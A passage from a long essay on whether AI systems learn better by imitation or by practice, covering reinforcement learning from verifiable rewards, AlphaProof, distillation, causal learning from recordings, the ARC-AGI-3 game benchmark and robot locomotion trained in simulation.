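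This probably explains some of DeepSeek's failures. When it tried reinforcement learning on two of its smaller base models, with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully, and the models tended to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more did improve. Qwen2-Math-7B, which was built for mathematics, also improved, despite having only 7 billion weights, so size may matter mainly because larger models have learned more from their training text.

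DeepSeek also tried searching through possible continuations of a text, as AlphaGo searches through possible moves. It found that text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and it could not train a value network good enough to guide the search. Sampling complete answers avoids both problems, but it works only if the base model already produces some answers worth rewarding.

### New abilities, or better odds?

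Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether RLVR teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. They compared models before and after RL training using pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights was about nine percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. When Yue and colleagues trained a model themselves, its success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% for a single attempt, while the share it could solve within 256 attempts fell.

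Training can raise a model's average success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it can solve at all. For example, a base model that solves each of ten problems 5% of the time will almost certainly solve all ten if it gets 256 attempts at each. Suppose that after training it solves six of them 80% of the time and the other four never. Its average for a single attempt has risen from 5% to 48%, but it now fails on four problems however many attempts it gets.

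A model given 256 attempts at a problem with a short numerical answer may guess it by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. In five of the six clear cases, at least one answer had a valid argument. The pattern was the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible.

They also found, on the only two problems they checked, that the base model gave a high probability to the answers its RL-trained version wrote. They concluded that RL-trained models remain bounded by their base models. If so, RLVR is like imitating chess players at low temperature, which removed the players' slips but still produced only moves that at least one of them would play.

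Pass@k can overstate the base model's usefulness, because it counts a problem as solved even if nobody could tell which of the 256 answers was right. A rare success is valuable if a checker can identify it, but otherwise only the reliable model is of much use. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result.

Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA tried longer training in *ProRL* (2025), giving a small model more than 2,000 steps of training on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some tasks that the starting model failed even with the most attempts tested. Training helped most on the tasks where the starting model did worst.

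*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training and suggests that the totals had hidden two opposite changes. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while others that it had been able to solve no longer were. As training went on, the losses cancelled more of the gains. When training used only problems with no success in eight attempts, the trained model solved more problems on difficult tests than the base model did, with 256 attempts each.

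However, a model can fail 256 times at a problem it is able to solve. If it solves the problem once in a thousand attempts on average, it will fail all 256 about 77% of the time, and would have a 23% chance of solving it in a second round of 256 without any more training. Some of the newly solvable problems may therefore be ones the model could already solve, but rarely, before training made success common.

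*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation which suggests that the dispute is partly about wording. Every step in a long argument has to be right, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. If a model gets each step right 70% of the time, it will complete a five-step argument about one time in six, which is often enough to learn from, but a 50-step argument only once in about 56 million attempts. If practice on short problems raises its accuracy to 95% per step, it will complete the 50-step argument about 8% of the time. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve problems that its base model had no realistic chance of solving.

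On this view, the base model limits what a learner can solve only if the learner has unlimited attempts. Random typing also has some chance of producing any given proof, as Yue and colleagues acknowledge, so we should ask what a learner can find in a realistic number of tries.

The losses still matter. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated attempts and a checker help most on problems where correct answers are rare, and that a model can lose the ability to solve these problems while its average score rises. The paper tests a training method that protects this ability, and most of the method's advantage comes from keeping what the base model could already do.

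Other researchers have looked inside the networks, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features, patterns of activity linked to reasoning, that had no detectable role early in reinforcement learning but a clear one by the end. It also found features that already existed in the base model and were only amplified by training. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studied how models internally represent arithmetic errors and concluded that training changed the models' written output but not these representations. The 13 features may also have existed in the base model without being used for reasoning, so they are at most suggestive evidence that training creates new features.

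### AlphaProof and the proof checker

AlphaProof is the clearest case of practice enabling a model to do what extra attempts alone could not. It writes proofs in Lean, a programming language with a checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The checker serves the same purpose as the rules in Go. When AlphaProof proposes a step, Lean either rejects it or returns what remains to be proved, so a clever but wrong argument cannot pass.

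Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe how Google DeepMind trained it.

1. A network with three billion weights learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics.
2. It imitated about 300,000 individual steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. It practised on about 80 million problems. People had written few problems in Lean, so a language model translated about a million ordinary ones, often in several versions. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each statement, using a search like AlphaZero's, and learned from its successes.

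Mistranslations did little harm in the third stage. If the translator turned a true theorem into a false statement, AlphaProof could still practise by disproving it. AlphaProof lost one point for each step, so training favoured short proofs. This stage took about 80,000 TPU-days, equivalent to running 4,000 of Google's TPU chips for 20 days.

Hubert and colleagues tested versions of AlphaProof from different points in this training on past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, excluding geometry. The final version solved about 30% of them with only 300 search simulations per problem. Earlier versions did not reach that level even with vastly more search. Yue and colleagues found the opposite, with the less-trained model catching up when given enough attempts. AlphaProof differs from their models in too many ways to identify the cause, but the differences include far more practice,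 a value function, and a checker that responded to every step.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof keeps learning during the test by generating many related problems, such as simpler or more general versions of the original, and practising on them. The solve rate on past IMO problems rose from 43.7% with 12 TPU-hours of search per problem to 58.3% with 500 TPU-days of this practice. Like the nearby enemy bases in Generals.io, the simpler versions are tasks the learner can succeed at before it can solve the original problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a curriculum can take a language model beyond the abilities of its base model.

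At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of extra practice. People translated the problems into Lean. For problems with an unknown answer, another language model suggested hundreds of candidates, most of which AlphaProof quickly refuted. Together with a separate geometry program, AlphaProof scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal.

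### Copying a strong explorer

Once a model has found good ways to reason, another can learn them by imitation, which developers call distillation. DeepSeek had R1 write about 800,000 answers and trained smaller models to reproduce them, without reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning directly on one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | Reinforcement learning on the base | Imitating R1 |
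|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| Mathematics problems (MATH-500) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The imitator did better on every test, most clearly on the competition problems. For this model, its own exploration was much less effective than training on the results of exploration by a model about twenty times its size. Yue and colleagues found that distillation also widened the range of problems a model could solve. A 7-billion-weight model distilled from R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested, while the RL-trained version of the same base did not.

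For these models, imitation extended what they could do, and their own exploration mostly made them more reliable. This counts heavily against the claim that every learner must explore for itself. It doesn't count against the weaker claim that some learner must explore, because the answers they imitated came from R1, which had practised. DeepSeek makes the same qualification, calling distillation economical and effective but saying that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

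Imitation also helped R1 itself. An intermediate version trained to imitate a few thousand examples of readable reasoning followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but scored 59.0% on the AIME, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. DeepSeek attributes the lower score to the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 74.0%.

### Does imitation generalise worse?

Scores on familiar kinds of problem don't show whether a learner has understood the task or memorised a way of doing it. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) tested this by changing the rules after training. (SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, is behaviour cloning on selected examples.) In one task, the model had to use arithmetic to make 24 from the values of four playing cards. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

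Reinforcement learning raised the success rate under the new rule from 11.5% to 15.0%, while further imitation lowered it to 3.4%. In a navigation task that used compass directions in training and left and right in the test, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of individual steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, while imitation lowered it to 1.3%. Chu and colleagues still needed some imitation first, because without it the model didn't follow the required format well enough for reinforcement learning to work.

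The result may be due more to the training examples than to imitation itself. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested the same card game and a box-pushing puzzle. They found that models failed largely because every training example had the same instructions, so the models could imitate the examples without using the instructions. Models trained on varied instructions handled new ones, and examples that included the reasoning helped with harder versions of the tasks. With both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning.

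The dashboard brake light example showed the same problem. If the rule never changes in the demonstrations, a model that imitates them can't learn that the answer depends on the rule. But the models trained by reinforcement learning had not seen a rule change either, and they held up better, so the lack of rule changes in training can't fully explain the gap that Chu and colleagues measured.

### Why practice beats more imitation

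It is odd, in theory, that practising helps at all. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2025) studies fine-tuning based on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. Developers can train the language model directly on these comparisons, or they can train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer and use its predictions as the reward for reinforcement learning. The second method works better in practice, even though the reward model is trained on the same comparisons and the language model can't create new information about people's preferences by writing answers. The paper proves that under idealised conditions the two methods produce the same model.

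Swamy and colleagues think reinforcement learning did better because checking an answer is often simpler than producing one. It takes about a minute to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051, but longer to find those two factors given only 8,051. If the rule for judging answers is simple, a learner can work it out from limited data and then search only among policies that do well by some simple rule. Training the policy directly means searching a far larger set. When they chose tasks in which producing an answer was about as simple as judging it, such as writing two-word summaries, reinforcement learning lost its advantage.

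The case for practice is stronger when rewards are verifiable, because the reward adds new information. A proof checker or a software test can pass an answer that nobody has written down. A model that learns from its own attempts also gets feedback on the mistakes it actually makes, as a DAgger learner does, whereas a textbook shows only the steps of someone who already knew how to solve the problem.

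### The theorems of 2026

By late 2026, AI systems without a body had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the points where a function connected with prime numbers equals zero. It failed, but building on decades of work by mathematicians, it showed that at least 67.2% of these points obey the hypothesis, up from 41.6%, according to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the hypothesis while working with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, reports that the proof fills more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge published it as millions of lines of Lean.

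Between these two results, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that an internal system had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The result is that a smooth flow obeying these equations can break down in finite time. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, and they reached this result after about 88 hours. Putting the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours.

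A dispute over credit shows why it matters how such a model was trained. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on related problems for almost a year, using AI tools that included OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their sessions. According to Willison, OpenAI told Buckmaster that the model did not look up user data but did not answer his question about training. If the model had learned from their drafts, part of the discovery would have been imitation.

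OpenAI has published summaries of the model's reasoning for some later results, which each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on average. But *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI's October announcement of those results, doesn't explain how the company trained the model. A more modest set of theorems is more useful for working out what imitation and practice each contribute, because the method behind them is public.

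*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) describes agents that use language models to write proofs in Lean. The best agent settled nine of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler agent, which only alternated between writing a proof and having Lean check it, solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones. AlphaProof complements this evidence because its training is documented in detail, although it was tested on competition problems that people had already solved.

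Nobody had written down proofs of the nine Erdős problems, so the agents could not have copied them. The agents went beyond what any individual demonstrator had done, but they used Lean to check their attempts, so their success isn't evidence that imitation alone is enough. A fairer test of the claim that imitation is limited would be a language model writing proofs with no checker and no practice on checkable problems. AlphaProof offers the closest comparison, and its solve rate rose steadily once it moved from imitating human proofs to practising.

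The same agents had to explore. Even the best one failed on 344 of the 353 problems, and the simple agent worked entirely by trial and error. But this exploration took place on a computer within a session, and failed attempts cost only money. It also started from a language model trained on much of what mathematicians had already found. These results support the view that discovery needs trial and error at some stage, but they give no reason to think that a learner must begin with it.

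An agent that sends a proof to Lean and reads the reply is acting and observing the result, but it has no limbs and doesn't move through space. Proving a new theorem evidently doesn't require a body. However, the models learned from the writing of people who may have needed bodies to develop mathematics.

Sutton replied to Patel that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the empirical world, and that still applies to these proofs. The axioms fix what is true, so a machine with a proof checker has the equivalent of a perfect simulator, as AlphaZero had for Go. The Navier–Stokes proof establishes that the equations allow a smooth flow to break down, but the equations are an idealisation, so only measurements of a real fluid could show whether water or air ever behaves like that.

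## Unfamiliar games: can exploration itself be learned by watching?

The agents that proved theorems knew the axioms before they started, but someone who meets a new game without instructions has to find out the rules. Watching other players may not be enough, because a recording shows which events happen together but often not which ones cause the others.

### The lamp and the gate

Suppose a game contains a lamp and a gate, and the player wants the gate open. In 100 recorded moments, the lamp is lit and the gate open 40 times, and the lamp is off and the gate shut 40 times. The lamp is lit with the gate shut ten times, and off with the gate open ten times. Two explanations fit these numbers:

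- The lamp controls the gate. The lamp is lit half the time, and the gate matches it 80% of the time.
- The gate controls the lamp. The gate is open half the time, and the lamp matches it 80% of the time.

A longer recording of the same kind would not help the player choose between them, because both predict the same proportions.

Observation means noting whether the lamp happens to be lit, while intervention means lighting it, whatever it would otherwise have done. The chance that the gate is open is usually written P(open | lit) when the player observes that the lamp is lit, and P(open | do(lit)) when the player lights it. P(open | lit) is 0.8 under both explanations. P(open | do(lit)) is 0.8 if the lamp controls the gate, but 0.5 if the gate controls the lamp, because in that case lighting the lamp by hand doesn't affect the gate. If the player lights the lamp 20 times and finds the gate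 open 16 times, that result is about 47 times as probable if the lamp controls the gate as it is if the gate controls the lamp.

The player doesn't have to light the lamp in person. A recording of somebody else lighting it by hand contains the same information, as long as the viewer can tell that a hand did it. Timing can also help, since causes come before effects, but it can mislead too. For example, a barometer falls before a storm without causing it.

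### What an adaptable agent has to know

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent can't adapt well to a wide enough range of changes without learning which explanation is right.

The changes they consider alter how things in the environment get their values, as when somebody wires the lamp permanently on. The agent knows about the change when it chooses what to do. Its regret is the reward it loses compared with the best possible choice. If its regret is zero under every such change, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct the causes and probabilities of everything that affects its reward. If its regret is small, the reconstruction is approximate.

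For example, somebody wires the lamp to stay on and offers the agent either one coin if the gate is open or a guaranteed 0.65 coins. The bet is worth 0.8 coins if the lamp controls the gate and 0.5 if it doesn't, so the agent needs the right explanation to choose well. An observer could also measure the probability the agent is using by varying the guaranteed payment until the agent's choice flips. The proof works similarly, but varies the mixture of changes instead of the payment.

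The theorem assumes that the agent's choice doesn't alter the things its reward depends on, and that no single choice is best under every change. It holds for almost all environments that meet these conditions. It shows what the agent must know, but not how the agent came to know it. Recordings of an undisturbed lamp and gate fit both explanations, so the agent must have either used interventions, its own or others', or started with correct assumptions.

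*General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves a related result for agents whose actions do change their surroundings. An agent that reliably reaches a wide range of many-step goals must contain a model that predicts the results of its actions, though an agent that pursues only immediate results need not. This bears on Sutton's view that language models lack a world model, because a language model that can reach enough many-step goals in an environment must have a model of that environment, even if it learned that model from text.

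### When guesses count as evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) showed how training a model to imitate recordings of experts acting in many environments can fail when the experts know something that the recordings leave out.

Their simplest example has two boxes, one with a prize inside and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on recordings of this expert correctly learns that the expert opens each box half the time and always finds a prize. But when the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, although its real chance is 50%. It makes this error because it treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, like the expert's.

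Ortega and colleagues also simulated a machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, but pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that has learned these numbers starts by giving every lever a 20% chance of being the best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. It should lower lever 3's chance to about 8%, but it raises it to 33%. In the recordings, a pull was a sign that the expert knew the lever was good, and the model treats its own pull the same way, which outweighs the evidence from the failure. The chance rises to 50% after a second failure and 67% after a third.

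Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. In two of their three sample runs, the model settled mainly on a wrong lever. They then changed the calculation to treat the model's own pulls as interventions, so that the model learned only from the coins. In all three runs with this change, the model ended up mostly pulling the best lever.

The same thing can happen in conversation. In a dialogue that Ortega and colleagues made up, a fast-food chatbot guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. The customer says the menu has tacos instead, but the chatbot's earlier guess is still in the text it is continuing, and it goes back to cheeseburgers.

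Here the recording leaves out the expert's reason for acting, unlike in the dashboard brake light example, where it contained a misleading clue. More recordings don't solve the problem, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and results. One remedy is to train the model much as DAgger does, with an expert who knows the hidden facts. Learning to adapt from recordings alone was still an open problem, according to Ortega and colleagues. They add that the effect is small where the observations reveal most of what the expert knew, and disappears if nothing relevant is hidden.

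### Copying learners instead of experts

That exception suggests a different kind of recording, in which the person starts out ignorant and learns by trying things. Such a recording contains everything that guides their choices.

Suppose each machine in a large collection has two levers. One lever pays a coin on 60% of pulls and the other on 80%, and the better lever is A on half of the machines and B on the rest. Experts who know each machine always pull the better lever. A model that clones them will choose at random on a new machine and then repeat its first choice forever, because nobody in the recordings ever switched. It will earn 0.7 coins per pull on average. Now suppose the recordings show learners who pull each lever fifty times and then stay with the one that paid more. A model that clones them will do the same on a new machine. It will pick the better lever about 98% of the time,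 and after its hundred trial pulls it will earn almost 0.8 coins per pull on average.

Laskin and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, tested this idea in two steps.

1. They trained separate reinforcement learning agents on many related tasks, one task each, and saved every agent's whole history, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones.
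2. They trained a single model to predict the next action in these histories from what came before, including the earlier attempts and their rewards.

In one family of tasks, the agent had to find an invisible goal in a room, observing only its own position. The agents improved over time, so to predict their actions accurately, a model had to predict a somewhat better policy than the one in the attempts so far. The model's inputs included the rewards, but it was trained only to predict actions, so this was behaviour cloning.

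Laskin and colleagues then gave the model new tasks and kept its weights fixed. It did badly at first but improved from one attempt to the next. A version trained only on the experts' final, successful behaviour did not learn this way. The model also needed less experience than the algorithm that produced its training data.

The tasks were small, and the new ones closely resembled the old ones; the goal might be in a different place, for instance. The model's context also had to cover several attempts, because a shorter one would not show the improvement the model was supposed to continue. The histories came from a great deal of trial and error. People rarely leave records this complete, since finished work usually omits the failures.

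In Laskin and colleagues' study, the model copied the way reinforcement learning improves a policy. Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, asked whether a model could learn to discover causes by running experiments. They trained agents on recordings of an experimenter working with a few variables whose effects on one another changed from episode to episode. The experimenter first intervened on the variables to find out which affected which, then used the results to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The agents learned only by imitating these recordings and never acted during training.

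At test time, the agents could act, and they faced causal links that had never appeared in the recordings. They ran useful experiments and used the links they found. They also experimented sensibly on new combinations of variables. So a learner that has watched somebody work out whether a lamp controls a gate may be able to test whether a lever controls a bridge.

Training the agents to predict written explanations of the results helped in a more complex environment, which they saw as images. Explanations could even help when two properties always occurred together in the training data, because the agents could learn from an explanation which of the two mattered. A language model trained only to predict text could also run experiments of this kind after reading a few examples with explanations in its prompt.

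Lampinen and colleagues warn against concluding that watching is as good as acting. Their environments were simplified, and they expect agents that train by acting to be more robust. A person also had to design the good strategy that the experimenter followed from the start. Still, their results and those of Laskin and colleagues show that a learner can acquire a method of exploring without exploring during its own training. It needs recordings of somebody who is still finding out what works, and recordings of experts who already know are a poor substitute.

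### Games without instructions

A harder test is a game unlike any the learner has met. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released a test made up of such games. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 small video games that its own studio designed to differ from existing games and from each other. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The games are turn-based, so quick reactions don't matter.

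Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play sometimes solves it, and later levels combine what the player learned earlier. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players had to rely on basic ideas about objects, shapes and motion. Of the 135 games, 110 are private. These are harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

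The score measures how many actions an agent needs, both to find out the rules and to use them. If the typical person who completes a level needs h actions and the agent needs a, the agent gets

(h / a)²

for that level, with a cap slightly above the human figure. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. An agent that completes the first three levels of a six-level game, using twice the human number of actions on each, scores about 7% for the game. Thinking is free, however long it takes.

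In an earlier preview, the number of actions only broke ties between agents that had completed the same number of levels, and *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) notes that a game could last up to 96,000 steps. Programs that map a game by trying one action after another could therefore do well in the preview, but they get almost no points under the new scoring.

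The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it the first time they saw it, which was the condition for a game to qualify. The average tester did much less well. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimated from the recorded games that the average was 48% on the public set.

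At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of any frontier model, 0.50%. The best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%. The testers stopped an agent once it had used five times as many actions as a human on a level, so every level it completed earned at least 4% of that level's full score. Claude's 0.50% therefore means it completed at most an eighth of the levels, counted by weight, so slowness alone doesn't explain the models' low scores.

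### Forgetting what it had found out

Part of the failure came from the test setup. OpenAI found that the software connecting its models to the games discarded a model's private reasoning after every move. The model could read its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. When the record grew too long, it lost the oldest moves as well.

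OpenAI changed two settings so that its GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning and summarised a long record instead of cutting it off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. This fits what Laskin and colleagues found in their small rooms. An agent with fixed weights can learn only from what is still in its context, so it loses what it has learned when that context is deleted. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet considered such settings fair because OpenAI had not developed them for this test and offered them to everyone.

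ARC Prize now reports scores from two setups. The standard setup is the same for every company, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup lets a model use its provider's methods for retaining the model's reasoning and summarising long sessions. The scores below are for private games.

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | |
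| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard scores of the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's results list. The list doesn't name the setup, but it must be the adapted one because the model's standard score is lower.

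The setup makes a large difference, but it doesn't explain the whole rise, because the best score in the standard setup alone went from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines even after machines could complete the games.

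Researchers disagree about how much of the early difficulty came from exploration. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the games in short strings of text, as closely as spatial puzzles allow, and people no longer needed fewer steps than AI models. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) likewise argues that perception matters more than planning. ARC-AGI-3's designers, however, point to one game in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% by itself and 97.1% on the same grids with software that researchers had written for such games. In another game it scored 0% both ways. The first result shows that the model could read at least some of the grids well enough, and the second shows that the researchers' strategy did not work in every game.

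### How the successful systems explored

The successful systems mostly wrote down what they thought the rules were and tested them. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in a shorthand it made up for each game. One note recorded the turn, the player's coordinates, and that the player was carrying nothing and facing west. Others listed what each control did and the order in which to use the controls.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run code, and the model wrote small programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding its way, then added rules for combat and for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened.

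Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built this method into the software around a model. The model writes the game's rules as a program, acts to test them, corrects the program, and uses it to plan its moves. Using Claude models whose weights stayed fixed, the system scored 99% on the public games. This somewhat overstates its performance, because the team used a second model to replay any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

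Smaller models also did well in a contest that barred internet access. Tufa Labs won the first stage with The Duck, an open model with 27 billion weights that played by writing and running Python code. According to ARC Prize (2026), its makers found that it did worse with tools they had built by hand than when it improvised. The runner-up relied more on people's ideas about how to explore. It followed fixed rules that favoured clicking on small shapes in rare colours, which are more likely to be buttons, and stopped it from clicking on kinds of object that had never reacted. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win the final with 72.56%.

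*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry in more detail. The agent tries a few actions at a time to test a guess about the rules. It records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files, which remain when its context fills up. Its best version scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Frieder did not train any weights on the test games or a separate policy for exploring. However, one submission switched after six hours to weights trained with reinforcement learning.

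These results don't show where the skill came from. All these systems use language models, which first learned to imitate text that includes lab reports, repair manuals and forum posts by people working out why a program crashes. In Lampinen and colleagues' terms, these are recordings of experimenters, often with explanations. But developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model practises trying things. OpenAI says it trains its models to reason before acting and to keep that reasoning throughout a session. It has not said whether GPT-6 Astra practised on games like these. ARC-AGI-3's designers worried that companies would train models on large numbers of imitations of their games, and kept most of the games private to make such training less useful.

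There is one hint that imitating text is not enough. The designers report that in March 2026, language models that answered without reasoning first did poorly even on the first ARC test, a set of static puzzles from 2019. A direct test would give ARC-AGI-3 to a base model with no reinforcement learning, along with plenty of context and a few examples of experiments. Until somebody publishes such a test, the small agents of 2022 and 2023 remain the clearest evidence that a learner can pick up exploration by watching.

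### Exploring to train, and exploring in use

So far, the claim that exploration is necessary has meant either that the learner itself must explore or that someone must have explored already. With these games, it also matters when the learner explores. It can explore during training, where the results change its weights, or during use, where they change only its context and notes.

DreamerV3 explored Minecraft during training, and its weights changed with what it found. GPT-6 Astra explored after training, with its weights fixed, when it worked out a new game in fewer moves than most people need. Laskin and colleagues' model explored only after training, because its training data recorded other agents' exploration.

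Every player of ARC-AGI-3 has to explore the game itself. A player who doesn't know whether the lamp controls the gate has to light it to find out, however good their training was. The evidence that a learner can skip trial and error during training is good for small environments. It is unclear for the systems that now play these games, since reinforcement learning probably shaped most of them, though that practice may have been in tasks very different from the game being played.

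Discoveries an agent makes in use are also easier to lose. Unless somebody saves its notes, GPT-6 Astra will start the same game from nothing the next day. This was Sutton's complaint about fixed weights, and files like those Frieder's agent keeps partly solve the problem. They work well when the discovery is a rule that fits in a line of text, such as which button turns the wheel. It is much harder to write down what a person learns when learning to ride a bicycle. ARC-AGI-3 favours discoveries that fit in a note because its games, as ARC Prize notes, are closed and deterministic, so an action that worked once will work again in the same situation.

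## Walking robots and racing drones: practice in simulation

Walking is as hard to put into words as riding a bicycle. A robot can't learn it by copying an animal's control signals, because nobody has a full record of the commands a dog's brain sends to its muscles, and a robot with electric motors couldn't use them anyway. Engineers used to write walking programs by hand, which took months for each new manoeuvre, but reinforcement learning has since replaced much of this work.

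Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, estimated that a robot practising in the real world would typically need weeks or months of continuous operation to learn a complex skill. A half-trained policy can also make sudden, chaotic movements that endanger the robot and anyone nearby. The researchers therefore trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about as big as a medium-sized dog, in a simulator that ran roughly a thousand times faster than real time.

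### Thirty-four days of practice in twenty minutes

Researchers have refined this method since 2019. The full recipe has five steps, though many projects leave one out.

1. A computer simulates many copies of the robot at once, all controlled by one policy, like the road users in Gigaflow.
2. Each copy earns reward for moving as commanded and staying upright.
3. The simulator varies the physics at random, for example by changing the friction of the ground or the mass of the robot's parts.
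4. A teacher policy learns first, using information that only a simulator can supply, and a student policy with only the real robot's sensors then copies it, as in the driving system DriveZero.
5. Engineers load the finished policy onto the real robot, usually without further training.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,096 ANYmals on a single graphics processor and skipped the fourth step. Training took less than 20 minutes. Each robot practised for about 12 minutes of simulated time, which adds up to 34 days across all of them.

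The main part of their reward is

exp(−|v* − v|² / 0.25)

where v* is the commanded velocity and v the actual one, in metres per second. If the command is to walk forward at 1 m/s, a robot that stands still earns 0.02 per step, one that manages half the speed earns 0.37, and one that reaches 0.9 m/s earns 0.96. Even a clumsy shuffle therefore earns more than standing still. Eight other terms reward it for turning as commanded and taking long steps, and penalise bouncing, jerky movements, high motor forces and collisions.

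The terrain also gets more difficult as the robots improve. A robot that crosses its patch of stairs starts its next attempt on higher stairs, and a robot that covers less than half the commanded distance goes back to lower ones. The reward doesn't specify which leg to move when, but the policy always ended up trotting. It often dragged a leg as well, until Rudin and colleagues adjusted the weights of the reward terms. A two-legged robot needed an extra reward for standing on one foot to learn to walk.

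Random variation matters because every simulator is somewhat wrong. If ξ stands for the friction, masses and other properties in one version of the physics, training looks for the weights that

maximise E_ξ[ E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T] ]

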